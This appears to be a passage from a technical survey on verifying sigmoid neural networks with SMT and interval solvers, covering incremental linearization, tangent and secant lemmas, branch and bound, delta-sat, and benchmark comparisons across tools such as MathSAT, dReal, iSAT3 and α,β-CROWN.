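Boxes have also returned in a new form in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which uses them to verify networks on Ising machines. This special hardware searches for good settings of many two-valued variables, but it has room for only a limited number of them, so a compact encoding is especially important.

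Li and colleagues build one staircase below each neuron's activation function and another above it, then use interval arithmetic to carry lower and upper bounds through the network. They prove that the true activations lie between these bounds and that the output error shrinks at least in proportion to the cell width. For a classifier, narrow enough cells therefore always make it possible to determine whether one class stays ahead of another, unless the smallest lead is exactly 0.

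The same reasoning gives a safe width for property B. Each staircase is at most w/4 away from the sigmoid, so the upper limit on y = h1 − h2 is at most w/2 too high. The true maximum is about 0.055 below 0.3, so any width below 0.11 is certain to work. The proof with boxes of width 0.125 succeeded only because their actual error was smaller than this worst case.

Li and colleagues also reduce the number of variables by numbering the cells in binary. Each staircase with 32 cells then needs only 5 two-valued variables to mark the active cell, whereas a simple encoding uses one per cell. The neuron still has 32 possible cells, so a search may have to consider just as many combinations.

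## Refining the approximation when a counterexample is false

A proof usually depends on only a few stretches of the curve, so boxes and lines chosen in advance are finer than necessary in most places. A solver can instead start with a coarse formula and tighten it only where a false solution shows that it is too loose. Pulina and Tacchella's tool also refined its formula after false solutions, but it shrank every box of every neuron each time. Later methods add a constraint only around the pre-activation where the neuron's output in the false solution differs from the sigmoid's true value.

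### Incremental linearization

Cimatti and colleagues developed such a method for formulas with exponentials and sines, called *incremental linearization*. It repeats a short series of steps:

1. Replace each exponential with an uninterpreted function and add a few axioms.
2. Give the formula to a solver for UFLRA. If it returns unsat, the original formula is unsat too, and the procedure stops.
3. If it returns sat, compare each function value in the solution with two fractions that enclose the true value.
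4. If a value lies outside its fractions, add a *lemma*, a linear condition that is true of the real function and excludes this value. Then go back to step 2.
5. If every value lies between its fractions, try to prove that the original formula really has a solution. If this fails, compute narrower fractions and return to step 3.

Each lemma is true of the actual function, so the formula is still an enclosure after any number of rounds. The same steps work if the uninterpreted function stands for the sigmoid.

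### Enclosing irrational values between fractions

Step 3 needs bounds on numbers such as σ(0.5), which is irrational. They come from the Taylor polynomials of the exponential function,

1 + z + z²/2! + … + zⁿ/n!.

For negative z, this sum is below e^z if n is odd and above it if n is even. At z = −0.5, stopping at n = 3 gives 29/48 and at n = 4 gives 233/384, so e^(−0.5) lies between about 0.6041 and 0.6068. For positive z, the sum is below e^z. Dividing it by 1 − z^(n+1)/(n+1)! gives an upper bound, as long as the divisor is positive.

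Since σ(0.5) = 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)) and σ(−0.5) = 1 − σ(0.5), the two fractions for e^(−0.5) give

```
384/617 ≤ σ(0.5)  ≤ 48/77      (0.6223 to 0.6234)
 29/77  ≤ σ(−0.5) ≤ 233/617    (0.3766 to 0.3777)
```

More terms give narrower bounds. The arithmetic is exact, but the fractions can become very long, particularly when the solver's solution already contains long ones. Cimatti and colleagues therefore replace a long pre-activation with a shorter fraction close to it, and increase the precision only as the rounds go on.

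### Tangent and secant lemmas

If the false value is too high where the curve bends downward, or too low where it bends upward, a tangent separates it from the curve. In the other two cases, the procedure draws two secants from the point on the curve at the false pre-activation, one to the nearest point on each side where the procedure has drawn secants before.

A tangent to e^z is a valid lower bound everywhere because the exponential always bends upward. A tangent to the sigmoid eventually crosses the curve on the other side of 0, so its lemma must state the range in which it applies. The sine is harder to handle because the direction in which it bends changes at multiples of π. No fraction equals π exactly, so Cimatti and colleagues need extra constraints on π to determine which way the curve bends. The sigmoid needs no such constraints because its only inflection point is at 0.

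The exact tangent at z = 0.5 has an irrational height and slope, so a solver that computes with rational numbers cannot use it. The procedure instead draws the line on the Taylor polynomial that bounds the function, which makes all the line's coefficients rational. This is safe for secants because raising both ends of an upper secant only moves it further from the curve.

Tangents need more care, because an error in the slope tilts the line. At z = −5, the Taylor polynomials of degree 13 and 14 enclose e^z to within about 0.07. The tangent to the lower polynomial at that point is roughly 0.707 + 0.1505z. At z = −2 this line equals 0.406, while e^(−2) is only about 0.135, so using it as a lower bound would exclude true values and could produce a false proof. An implementation has to use enough terms or check the line against the curve before adding it.

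### Property B in two rounds

Suppose the formula for property B (y ≤ 0.3) starts with only the range axiom, 0 < f(z) < 1, and the solver returns this solution:

```
x = 0.25
z1 =  0.5    f(z1) = 0.9
z2 = −0.5    f(z2) = 0.3
y  =  0.6
```

The fractions above show that 0.9 is too high and 0.3 too low. The sigmoid bends downward at 0.5 and upward at −0.5, so both values call for a tangent. The tangent at 0.5 is about 0.50496 + 0.23500z. Rounded up to 0.505 + 0.235z, it stays above the sigmoid for every z from −1 upward. By symmetry, 0.495 + 0.235z stays below the sigmoid for every z up to 1. The lemmas are

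```
(assert (=> (>= z1 (- 1.0))
            (<= (f z1) (+ 0.505 (* 0.235 z1)))))
(assert (=> (<= z2 1.0)
            (>= (f z2) (+ 0.495 (* 0.235 z2)))))
```

Wherever both apply, y is at most 0.010 + 0.235(z1 − z2) = 0.245. Since z2 never exceeds 1, both apply whenever z1 ≥ −1, that is, when x ≥ −0.5. One round of refinement has therefore excluded every false solution in three quarters of the input range.

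The next false solution must have x below −0.5. It might be x = −0.75, with f(−1.5) = 0.4 and f(−2.5) = 0.05. The true value of σ(−1.5) is about 0.182, so 0.4 is too high, and the curve bends upward there. This calls for secants. With −2 and 0 as the neighbouring points, the rounded lemmas are

```
(assert (=> (and (<= (- 2.0) z1) (<= z1 (- 1.5)))
            (<= (f z1) (+ 0.3722 (* 0.1264 z1)))))
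(assert (=> (and (<= (- 1.5) z1) (<= z1 0.0))
            (<= (f z1) (+ 0.5001 (* 0.2117 z1)))))
```

For z1 below −1, the lines keep f(z1) below 0.2884. Because f(z2) is positive, y stays below 0.3, and the solver returns unsat. The value f(−2.5) = 0.05 is also false and would get its own tangent, but the proof does not need it. The proof uses four lines, whose positions did not have to be chosen in advance.

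### Confirming the counterexample to property C

Property C (y ≤ 0.24) is false, so no number of lemmas will make its formula unsat. After some rounds the solver may return x = 0.25 with h1 = 0.6225 and h2 = 0.3775. Both values lie between their fractions, so this assignment can't be excluded at this precision. But neither value is exact, so the assignment alone does not prove that the real network violates the property.

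Cimatti and colleagues settle the matter with a second query. They fix the pre-activations at 0.5 and −0.5, let h1 and h2 take any values between their fractions, and ask whether some choice makes the original formula false. If the solver returns unsat, every choice makes the formula true, including the sigmoid's actual values, whatever their later digits are. Here the smallest possible output is

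384/617 − 233/617 = 151/617 ≈ 0.2447.

No choice brings y down to 0.24, so the second query is unsat and the violation is real. Cruder fractions would not have been enough to show this. For example, stopping the Taylor sum at n = 2 gives e^(−0.5) ≤ 5/8, which guarantees only y ≥ 3/13, or about 0.231.

This query must use h1 − h2 in place of y. If y were fixed, the equation y = h1 − h2 would fail as soon as h1 changed. In a network with several sigmoid layers, the same problem affects the pre-activations of every layer after the first. They are weighted sums of activations that the query allows to vary, so they can't stay fixed, and the query cannot confirm the violation. A simpler check that works for any depth fixes only the input and uses interval arithmetic to compute lower and upper bounds through the network. If the lower bound on y is above the limit, the counterexample is genuine.

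### Results against dReal, iSAT3 and MetiTarski

Cimatti and colleagues built the method into the solver MathSAT and tested it on 2,512 problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The problems came from models of physical systems with discrete switches, from mathematical inequalities, and from the collection distributed with dReal. The competitors were dReal and iSAT3, which both work by narrowing intervals, and MetiTarski, a theorem prover for inequalities with functions such as the exponential. The table counts definite answers only:

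| problems | number | MathSAT | dReal | MetiTarski |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| physical systems | 887 | 625 (72 sat) | 392 | not run |
| mathematical inequalities | 681 | 210 | 285 | 530 |
| dReal's collection | 944 | 71 (3 sat) | 102 | not run |
| total | 2,512 | 906 | 779 | |

The comparison favours MathSAT somewhat, because dReal never returns a definite sat answer. The extra query for confirming solutions raised the number of sat answers from MathSAT on the physical systems from 44 to 72.

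iSAT3 needs limits on all variables, so it ran on versions in which every variable lies between −300 and 300. It solved 505 of the physical systems, against 640 for MathSAT and 403 for dReal. On the inequalities it was almost level with MathSAT, 212 to 215, while dReal solved 302.

Together, the solvers settled 1,353 problems, about 50% more than MathSAT alone. No method dominated, though MetiTarski had an especially large lead on the inequalities, which come from its own collection. MetiTarski is reportedly ineffective with more than about ten real variables, which rules it out for most networks.

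### The hidden product in the sigmoid

MathSAT's version of the method has lemmas for the exponential but none for the sigmoid. A user would therefore have to write the sigmoid as

h · (1 + e^(−z)) = 1.

Linear arithmetic cannot express the product of h and e^(−z), so the method replaces it with another uninterpreted function and refines that as well.

The values for the exponential and the product can now both be wrong, and an error in one can offset an error in the other. For example, the solver can get the false value h1 = 0.9 at z1 = 0.5 by setting e^(−0.5) to 1/9, which satisfies the equation exactly because 0.9 · (1 + 1/9) = 1. A tangent lemma for the exponential then forces the solver to raise 1/9 to about 0.606. The solver can still keep h1 = 0.9 by setting the product h1 · e^(−0.5) to 0.1, although 0.9 · 0.606 is about 0.545.

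The product needs its own lemmas. Let p stand for h · e, where e is now short for e^(−z). The number (h − 0.9)(e − 0.6) is never negative if h ≥ 0.9 and e ≥ 0.6. Multiplying out gives the linear condition

if h ≥ 0.9 and e ≥ 0.6, then p ≥ 0.6h + 0.9e − 0.54.

This excludes p = 0.1, but the solver can move to h = 0.89, where the condition does not apply, and set p to 0.11. Preventing this takes further lemmas. A tangent drawn directly on the sigmoid excludes 0.9, 0.89 and every other value above the line in one step.

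Lemmas made for the sigmoid are therefore likely to be much more efficient, though they require some programming. The tests with dReal support this. On its own collection, dReal proved 102 problems unsat in their original form, but only 44 after Cimatti and colleagues rewrote the other functions in terms of exponentials and sines.

### Refinement for S-shaped activations

In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) refine the approximation of the sigmoid directly. They wanted to prove that image classifiers withstand realistic changes such as fog, blur or a slanted camera view. No simple formula describes such changes, so they trained a second network to generate them, then joined the two networks and verified the combination. The generator ends in one sigmoid per output value, which makes 784 for MNIST's handwritten digits and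 3,072 for CIFAR-10's small colour photographs.

Wu and colleagues start with one lower and one upper line per sigmoid and pass the problem to Marabou. If Marabou returns a false solution, they look for sigmoids with wrong values and add a bound made of two line segments. The segments meet on the curve at the pre-activation value from the false solution. They prove that two segments are enough to separate the false point from an S-shaped curve over the neuron's whole range.

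For the false value 0.9 at z1 = 0.5, with z1 between −2 and 2, a bound of this type is

```
h1 ≤ 0.522 + 0.201·z1    if z1 ≤ 0.5
h1 ≤ 0.505 + 0.235·z1    if z1 > 0.5
```

The right-hand segment is the tangent used for property B. The left-hand segment is flatter, so that it stays above the curve over the whole range, down to −2. This makes the bound on the left looser, and at z1 = 0 it allows values up to 0.522, whereas the tangent lemma allowed 0.505.

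Each piecewise-linear bound adds a case distinction that Marabou must handle, so the method adds at most 30 of these bounds in the first round and doubles the limit each round after that. Starting with many fine segments everywhere was much slower in the reported tests.

Their soundness theorem states that the procedure reports a proof only if the property holds for the network with the true sigmoid. As with incremental linearization, this is because every added bound still allows all true values.

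To measure the benefit, Wu and colleagues increased the strength δ of the image change in steps of 0.02 until the verifier failed or used up 20 minutes. They averaged the largest provable δ over 100 test images. These are the results for one pair of networks per dataset:

| method | MNIST, slanted digits | CIFAR-10, fog |
|---|---|---|
| fixed lines, no search | 0.104 | 0.219 |
| fixed lines, Marabou's search | 0.139 (8 seconds) | 0.273 (34 seconds) |
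| lines with refinement | 0.157 (84 seconds) | 0.287 (141 seconds) |

Over all ten pairs of networks, refinement raised the average by about 5% to 13% compared with Marabou's search alone, a modest gain for several times the running time. It took only 0.6 to 4.5 rounds on average.

The gains were larger for sigmoid classifiers on MNIST, where each pixel of an image could change slightly. Refinement started from the results of PRIMA, a tool that bounds groups of neurons jointly, and raised the number of images with a proof from 52 to 65 on one network, 65 to 75 on another, and 56 to 63 on a third. On a fourth, with nine layers of 100 neurons, the number rose from 57 to 96.

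At least four of these 96 "proofs" must be false. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, attacked the same network and found that at most 92 of the 100 images could be robust. The theorem covers only the algorithm, so a bug or rounding error in the program can still break the guarantee. *SoundnessBench* (2024), a set of test problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples, later exposed bugs in the 2023 version of Marabou and in two other leading verifiers.

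### Splitting the input range of a sigmoid

Shi and colleagues tighten the lines without using false solutions. Their method, GenBaB, is part of the verifier α,β-CROWN and uses *branch and bound*. It first tries to prove the property with one pair of lines per neuron. If that fails, it splits the range of one pre-activation in two and treats each half as a separate problem with new, tighter lines. It discards every part for which the lines prove the property and keeps splitting the others until none are left or time runs out.

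One cut is enough for the true property y ≤ 0.25 in the running example, which no lines over the full ranges can prove. Cut the range of z1 at 0:

| part | upper line for h1 | lower line for h2 | limit on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 ≥ 0 | 0.505 + 0.235·z1 | 0.495 + 0.235·z2 | 0.245 |
| z1 ≤ 0 | 0.5 + 0.19·z1 | 0.458 + 0.19·z2 | 0.232 |

For z1 ≤ 0, the upper line is a chord with its slope rounded, and it lies much closer to the curve than any single line over the full range.

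GenBaB must choose which neuron to cut and where. For ReLU the only sensible place is 0, but a sigmoid can be cut anywhere. Shi and colleagues compute good cutting points in advance, choosing for each possible range the point that leaves the smallest total area between the bounding lines on both sides of the cut. They store these points in a table, which took 49 seconds to build for a sigmoid network, and the tool reuses it for every image. To choose the neuron, the tool estimates how much each cut would improve the final bound, reusing lines from the initial attempt to avoid a full calculation.

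Refinement needs a solver that returns a full solution, and it tightens the formula where that solution is false. Branch and bound differs mainly in needing only bounds on the output, which a graphics processor can compute for many parts at once. But the lines alone never produce a counterexample, so a separate attack has to find any genuine violations.

On the four MNIST classifiers, the numbers of images with a proof were as follows:

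| network | PRIMA with refinement | α,β-CROWN without cutting | α,β-CROWN with GenBaB | limit found by attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 layers of 100 | 65 | 62 | 71 | 93 |
| 6 layers of 200 | 75 | 81 | 83 | 99 |
| 9 layers of 100 | 96 (disputed) | 62 | 62 | 92 |
| small convolutional | 63 | 84 | 92 | 97 |

GenBaB did better than refinement on all three networks with undisputed results. Part of this advantage comes from the lines in α,β-CROWN, which beat refinement on two of the three networks even without cutting. Cutting did not help on the nine-layer network. Shi and colleagues think the initial bounds there were too loose to repair, possibly because the network was not trained for robustness.

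Cutting made a bigger difference on sigmoid networks trained for robustness on CIFAR-10. The test included only images that simple linear bounds could not verify and an attack could not break. With a limit of 300 seconds, GenBaB raised the number of proofs from 28 to 58 out of 100 on the smallest network, and from 16 to 24 on the widest.

### The 2026 competition

The yearly VNN-COMP competition runs verifiers on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that α,β-CROWN won again, with 2,344 points in the main track. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 2,279. PyRAT and NeuralSAT followed with considerably lower scores.

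Five of the benchmarks in the main track include sigmoids or other smooth functions. The table gives the number of problems that each of these four tools solved:

| benchmark | smooth functions | problems | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| slanted digits | sigmoid | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| computer systems | sigmoid | 194 | 194 | 184 | 163 | 121 |
| object detection | sigmoid | 72 | 66 | 64 | 50 | 64 |
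| power grid | sigmoid, sine, cosine | 69 | 68 | 66 | 40 | 48 |
| vision transformers | softmax | 200 | 123 | 111 | 70 | 63 |

The four sigmoid benchmarks also contain ReLU, so they do not test the tools on a network made only of sigmoid layers. The slanted digits come from Wu and colleagues. Six tools now solve all 72 problems, and a deliberately simple baseline that uses an attack and linear bounds, without cutting, solves 61.

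A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, far more than the winner. This result deserves caution because the benchmark's designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, so the benchmark would rarely expose a false proof. ACT also gave seven incorrect answers on the slanted digits.

General SMT solvers no longer compete at this level. None of the 13 entrants was a general SMT solver, and Marabou did not take part either. NeuralSAT still uses the DPLL(T) scheme of SMT solvers, with a theory solver built for networks, and the competition's original format for properties was a subset of SMT-LIB. Ladner and colleagues note that, as in the previous year, the best tools combined linear bounds, computed on graphics processors, with branch and bound. Such a tool is the better choice for a large sigmoid network, but a general solver still makes sense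 for a small network or for a property that mixes the network with other logical conditions.

### Why refinement may never end

Refinement does end if the property holds with some margin and the inputs are bounded. In property B, for example, the true output never exceeds 0.245, so a false solution with y > 0.3 must have h1 too high or h2 too low by at least 0.027. Each new line passes almost exactly through the curve at the false pre-activation, and the slopes of the line and the curve are both between 0 and 1/4, so the two are at most about 0.025 apart within a distance of 0.1. This gap is too small for a later false solution to have the same error at the same neuron within that distance, at least on the same side of 0. Each pre-activation has a range of length 4, so only a few dozen errors are possible.

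This argument fails when the largest output equals the limit, as with the mirrored network y = σ(x) + σ(−x) and the property y ≤ 1. Any finite set of lines leaves a small gap above the curve at almost every point, so each round excludes one false solution and leaves others. Without the symmetry axiom, refinement never ends. Branch and bound has the same problem, since smaller ranges narrow the gap without closing it.

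The procedure can also fail to terminate when a true counterexample exists. In the running example, the property "y is never exactly 0.2" is false because the output rises continuously from 0.072 at x = −1 to 0.245 at x = 0.25. However, no fraction x gives exactly 0.2, since e is transcendental. To confirm a solution, the query would need every value between the fractions for h1 and h2 to give y = 0.2, which is impossible however close the fractions are. The solver therefore keeps finding better candidates without confirming any. Checking whether y can lie between 0.199 and 0.201 avoids the problem, because whole intervals of inputs then satisfy the formula.

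## Using a solver that computes with the exponential function

Some solvers accept the exponential function in their input, so a file can define the sigmoid exactly and leave the approximation to the solver. In the running example, two lines fill the gap:

```
(assert (= (* h1 (+ 1.0 (exp (- z1)))) 1.0))
(assert (= (* h2 (+ 1.0 (exp (- z2)))) 1.0))
```

MathSAT and cvc5 handle such conditions by incremental linearization. The solvers iSAT and dReal use *interval constraint propagation*, which needs no lines or lemmas.

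### Shrinking intervals forwards and backwards

The solver keeps an interval for every variable and uses each constraint to cut away values that cannot be part of a solution. For h = σ(z), it can do this in two directions. If z lies between l and u, and h between p and q, the rules are

```
forward:   σ(l), rounded down    ≤ h ≤  σ(u), rounded up
backward:  σ⁻¹(p), rounded down  ≤ z ≤  σ⁻¹(q), rounded up

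σ⁻¹(h) = −ln(1/h − 1)
```

The solver keeps only the overlap between the new interval and the old one. Grundt and colleagues, who built these rules into iSAT, set σ⁻¹ to −∞ for values of 0 or less and to +∞ for values of 1 or more. The solver rounds bounds outward to the next floating-point number, so no true solution is lost. In their printed algorithms, the tests for infinite and limiting values appear to be swapped between the two directions.

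Take property B (y ≤ 0.3) and the piece of the input range from x = 0.25 to x = 0.3125. The forward rules give

```
z1 from  0.5      to  0.625
z2 from −0.5      to −0.375
h1 from  0.62245  to  0.65136
h2 from  0.37754  to  0.40734
y  from  0.21511  to  0.27382
```

The negated property requires y > 0.3, but y is at most about 0.2738, so this piece contains no counterexample. The limits on h1 are the same as those of the box listed for this cell in the hand-made encoding's file, but here the solver calculates them when they are needed.

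The backward rules make it unnecessary to cut the range into such pieces. Over the full range, h2 is at least 0.047, so y > 0.3 requires h1 > 0.347. The inverse sigmoid turns this into z1 > −0.631, and so x > −0.316. In the same way, h1 is at most 0.881, which forces h2 below 0.581 and x below 0.664. The narrower range of x then gives narrower ranges for both activations, and the process repeats:

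| round | remaining range of x | largest y on that range |
|---|---|---|
| start | −1 to 1 | 0.83 |
| 1 | −0.316 to 0.664 | 0.63 |
| 2 | −0.073 to 0.481 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.082 to 0.346 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.208 to 0.226 | 0.25 |

After the fourth round, no remaining input can give an output above 0.3, so property B is proved.

For property C (y ≤ 0.24), the range shrinks towards the interval from 0.103 to 0.397 but no further, because both ends are solutions of y = 0.24. The solver must then split an interval, for instance at x = 0.25, and examine each half separately. Grundt and colleagues describe iSAT's search as alternating between shrinking and splitting. When an interval becomes empty, the solver undoes its latest choices and tries an unexplored part. If none remains, the formula is unsat.

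Shrinking the intervals can also be very slow. In the mirrored network y = σ(x) + σ(−x) with x between −1 and 1, a search for y > 1.001 raises the lower limit on σ(x) by only 0.001 per round, so without splitting, the solver needs about 230 rounds to reach a contradiction. For y > 1, the intervals do not shrink at all.

### What delta-sat means

A solver that only splits and shrinks needs a rule for when to stop. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, proposed one with a precise guarantee. The user chooses a small positive number δ, and the solver gives one of two answers:

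- *unsat*: the original formula has no solution.
- *delta-sat*: the formula has a solution after a loosening by δ.

Loosening a formula means writing every condition as an equation f = 0 and replacing that equation with |f| ≤ δ. An inequality such as y > 0.3 becomes y − 0.3 − v = 0 with a new positive variable v, so its loosened form allows any y above 0.3 − δ. If the solver answers unsat, the original formula is unsatisfiable. If the original formula is unsatisfiable but its loosened form is satisfiable, the solver may return either answer.

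The loosening also applies to the equations of the network. In the running example, these allowances and the one on the property can together raise the limit that y appears to exceed by at most 4.5δ. The website of dReal, which implements this scheme, gives 0.001 as the default δ, so the total is at most 0.0045. The true maximum of y is about 0.2449, which determines the permitted answers:

| property | true? | permitted answer with δ = 0.001 |
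|---|---|---|
| y ≤ 0.24 | no | delta-sat |
| y ≤ 0.245 | yes | unsat or delta-sat |
| y ≤ 0.25 | yes | unsat |
| y ≤ 0.3 | yes | unsat |

A delta-sat answer therefore does not refute a property. The user can run the real network on the reported input or repeat the query with a smaller δ, set through dReal's `--precision` option. Substituting the equations into one another also helps, because dReal then loosens only the single condition σ(2x) − σ(2x − 1) > 0.3 instead of six conditions.

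Gao and colleagues prove that this problem is decidable when every variable has a bounded range, even with exponentials and sines. Their proof uses a grid fine enough that every input has a nearby grid point where each function's value differs by less than δ/4. An algorithm computes every function at the grid points to within δ/8. If the computed values satisfy the conditions to within δ/2 at some grid point, the algorithm returns delta-sat. Otherwise, every input violates some condition by at least δ/8, and the algorithm returns unsat.

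Loosening the formula also lets the solver stop on exact ties. For the mirrored network and the property y ≤ 1, the loosened formula is satisfiable for every δ, so the solver may return delta-sat instead of splitting forever. The property is true, but no choice of δ guarantees that the solver will prove it.

The grid can have exponentially many points, so practical solvers use *branch and prune* instead:

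1. Take a box, meaning one interval for each variable, from a list.
2. Shrink it with the constraints until none of them shrinks it further.
3. If it is empty, discard it.
4. If every side is shorter than a chosen length ε, return delta-sat.
5. Otherwise, split it in two, return both halves to the list and repeat.
6. If the list runs out, return unsat.

The length ε must be small enough that no function in the formula changes by δ or more across such a box. Gao and colleagues show that the procedure keeps its guarantee exactly when the shrinking step never enlarges a box, never discards a true solution, and empties any box on which interval arithmetic rules out a solution. Inward rounding would break the second condition and could produce a false proof. Without the third condition, a solver could shrink the range of x in x² + 1 = 0 from [−1, 1] to the point 1 and return delta-sat, although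 x² + 1 equals 2 there.

The loosened problem is NP-complete for formulas with exponentials and sines if the variable ranges and the available functions are fixed in advance. Zufferey (2016) explains in slides on dReal that proving unsat is harder than finding a solution, because a lucky guess of one small box is enough for delta-sat, but unsat may require showing that exponentially many small boxes contain no solution.

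### Candidate solutions in iSAT

iSAT stops in a similar way but gives a weaker kind of positive answer. According to Scheibler (2016), in *iSAT3 Manual*, it searches until it is left with a "sufficiently small" part of the search space in which it can derive no contradiction. Grundt and colleagues call this a candidate solution. It consists of one interval per variable in which a solution might lie, and the user has to analyse it further. Unlike delta-sat, it does not guarantee that a formula loosened by a chosen amount has a solution.

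iSAT3 can also confirm a solution exactly. In Scheibler's first example, it searches for whole numbers with a² + b² = c² and returns 3, 4 and 5, with the message that all values in the given intervals satisfy the formula. Taken literally, that message can never apply to the running example. An interval for h1 that contains more than one number includes values other than σ(z1), and single floating-point values cannot work for both activations because they are all fractions.

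The input format differs from SMT-LIB, and every variable needs a lower and an upper bound. Property B looks like this:

```
DECL
  real [-1, 1] x;
  real [-2, 2] z1;
  real [-3, 1] z2;
  real [0, 1]  h1, h2;
  real [-1, 1] y;

EXPR
  z1 = 2 * x;
  z2 = 2 * x - 1;
  h1 * (1 + exp(-z1)) = 1;
  h2 * (1 + exp(-z2)) = 1;
  y = h1 - h2;
  y > 0.3;
```

Scheibler recommends making the ranges as small as possible to save time. Each range must still contain every value that its variable can take, or the solver might miss a counterexample.

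### A dedicated rule, a composition or boxes

The condition h1 · (1 + exp(−z1)) = 1 contains several operations, and iSAT applies a separate rule to each. For z1 between 0.5 and 0.625, exp(−z1) lies between about 0.535 and 0.607, the sum between 1.535 and 1.607, and h1 between 0.622 and 0.652. The dedicated sigmoid rule computes the same interval for h1, apart from rounding, in one step.

Grundt and colleagues tested whether the dedicated rule saves time. They also tried boxes of width 0.5 between −8 and 8, plus one box on each side for the rest of the number line. Their test case was a simplified train control system. A network receives a train's speed and position and the position of the train ahead, and outputs advice on whether to brake. The train must brake if it would otherwise have to decelerate at more than 0.7 metres per second squared to stop 400 metres behind the other train.

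They trained 16 networks with two to five hidden layers of 12, 25, 50 or 100 neurons each, giving between 24 and 500 hidden neurons. For each network, iSAT searched for an input on which the network does not advise braking, in four scenarios:

- any input at all;
- the other train is really ahead;
- the speed is above 25 metres per second and the other train is 20 kilometres ahead;
- the speed is above 25 metres per second and both trains are within the first 800 metres of track.

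In the last scenario, braking is always right, so a good network should give unsat. The third should have solutions. With a limit of four hours per run, the results were:

| encoding | finished runs, of 64 | total time | time spent on finished runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| dedicated rule | 36 | 4.87 days | about 5 hours |
| composition from exp | 32 | 5.74 days | about 10 hours |
| boxes | 26 | 7.14 days | about 19 hours |

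The last column is the total time minus four hours for each unfinished run. These runs took up most of the total time. The dedicated rule was never noticeably slower than the composition. Boxes were often at least ten times slower, but much faster on a few runs.

In the last scenario, the solver proved with each of the first two encodings that two networks always advise braking, one with two layers of 25 neurons and the other with two layers of 50. With boxes, it proved this for no network. It ended with a candidate solution on one of those two networks and ran out of time on the other.

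Grundt and colleagues suspect that the boxes did badly because every neuron adds many cases, which makes the logical part of the problem much harder. They left testing this explanation for future work. The width probably mattered too, since boxes of width 0.5 are too coarse to prove even property B in the running example. iSAT can also already compute a tight box for any interval, so the fixed boxes add cases but no new information. The result is therefore weak evidence against using boxes in a linear solver, which has no built-in rule for the sigmoid.

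They then dropped the boxes and ran two harder tests with the improved version of iSAT that builds balanced sums. In the first, the speed was between 20 and 80 metres per second and the trains were at most 400 metres apart, so the network always had to advise braking. The dedicated rule finished on 8 of the 16 networks and proved 6 safe. The composition finished on 4 and proved 2, both of which the dedicated rule also proved. Success did not depend on size alone, since the six included a network with four layers of 50 neurons but not the one with two layers of 25, for which the property may be false.

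The second test used digit recognition on the MNIST images. Two networks with 588 and 1,176 hidden neurons gave 360 queries in total. Here the dedicated rule made almost no difference:

| encoding | proved | out of time |
|---|---|---|
| dedicated rule | 119 | 241 |
| composition from exp | 118 | 242 |

The proofs were spread almost evenly over the two network sizes, and running times were nearly equal for most queries. Grundt and colleagues could not explain why the advantage had disappeared. They note that the composition adds auxiliary variables that the solver can also split on, and that these extra choices may sometimes help. They recommend writing a dedicated rule only for activation functions common enough to justify the work. The composition needs no changes to the solver, so it also suits less common ones.

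### MathSAT and cvc5 on electric-motor networks

The solvers that use incremental linearization performed worse in Guidotti, Pandolfo and Pulina (2023), *Leveraging Satisfiability Modulo Theory Solvers for Verification of Neural Networks*. The networks were trained on data from 185 hours of sensor recordings and used nine inputs to predict two temperatures and the torque of an electric motor. They came in five sizes, with one hidden layer of 16, 32 or 64 neurons, or two layers of 16 and 8 or of 32 and 16. Each size had a ReLU, a sigmoid and a tanh version.

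The property was that small changes to the inputs cause only small changes in the outputs. Inputs could vary by 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, and outputs had to change by less than 0.1 or less than 1. This gave 30 queries per activation function, each with a limit of one hour. The four solvers ran with default settings, but Z3 and Yices2 did not support the exponential function and could attempt only the ReLU queries:

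| solver | ReLU | sigmoid | tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathSAT | 29 | 7 | 0 |
| cvc5 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Z3 | 26 | not supported | not supported |
| Yices2 | 26 | not supported | not supported |

All seven sigmoid results were proofs, and all concerned the looser limit of 1 on the output change. The data were scaled to between 0 and 1 or between −1 and 1, so a change of 1 covers at least half of the range, and the proofs establish little about the motor. They do allow a direct comparison of MathSAT's running times on networks of the same size:

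| hidden neurons | input change | ReLU | sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.001 | 0.04 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| 16 | 0.01 | 0.03 seconds | 1.9 seconds |
| 16 | 0.1 | 4.6 seconds | 6.1 seconds |
| 32 | 0.001 | 0.05 seconds | 25 minutes |
| 16 and 8 | 0.001 | 0.06 seconds | 3.5 minutes |
| 16 and 8 | 0.01 | 0.06 seconds | 54 seconds |
| 16 and 8 | 0.1 | 5.1 seconds | 13 minutes |

Doubling the single layer from 16 to 32 neurons made the sigmoid query with the smallest input change take about 600 times as long. Guidotti and colleagues nevertheless conclude that MathSAT and cvc5 are the most suitable SMT solvers for verifying neural networks, though the evidence for cvc5 comes entirely from the ReLU queries.

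They encoded the sigmoid as 1/(e^(−z) + 1), so the solver must approximate a quotient as well as an exponential. The poor results may therefore be partly due to the encoding. A test with lemmas written for the sigmoid would show how much, but they aimed to evaluate the solvers as supplied.

The proofs from iSAT on networks with hundreds of neurons look much better, but the two studies used different networks, properties and time limits. Neither study ran dReal.

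### Which solvers accept exp in 2026

| solver | support for exp | method |
|---|---|---|
| cvc5 | yes | incremental linearization |
| MathSAT | yes | incremental linearization |
| dReal | yes | intervals, with delta-sat |
| iSAT3 | yes, in its own input format | intervals, with candidate solutions |
| Yices2 | in a 2026 prototype | polynomial arithmetic with refinement |
| Z3 | none found | |

cvc5's *Theory Reference* tells users to add a T to the name of the logic, as in `QF_NRAT`, or to choose `ALL`. The programming interface of MathSAT has a function that builds exp(t), and others for the sine, the logarithm and powers. The example on dReal's website declares the logic `QF_NRA` even though it contains a sine, so the first line of the file may have to change from one solver to another.

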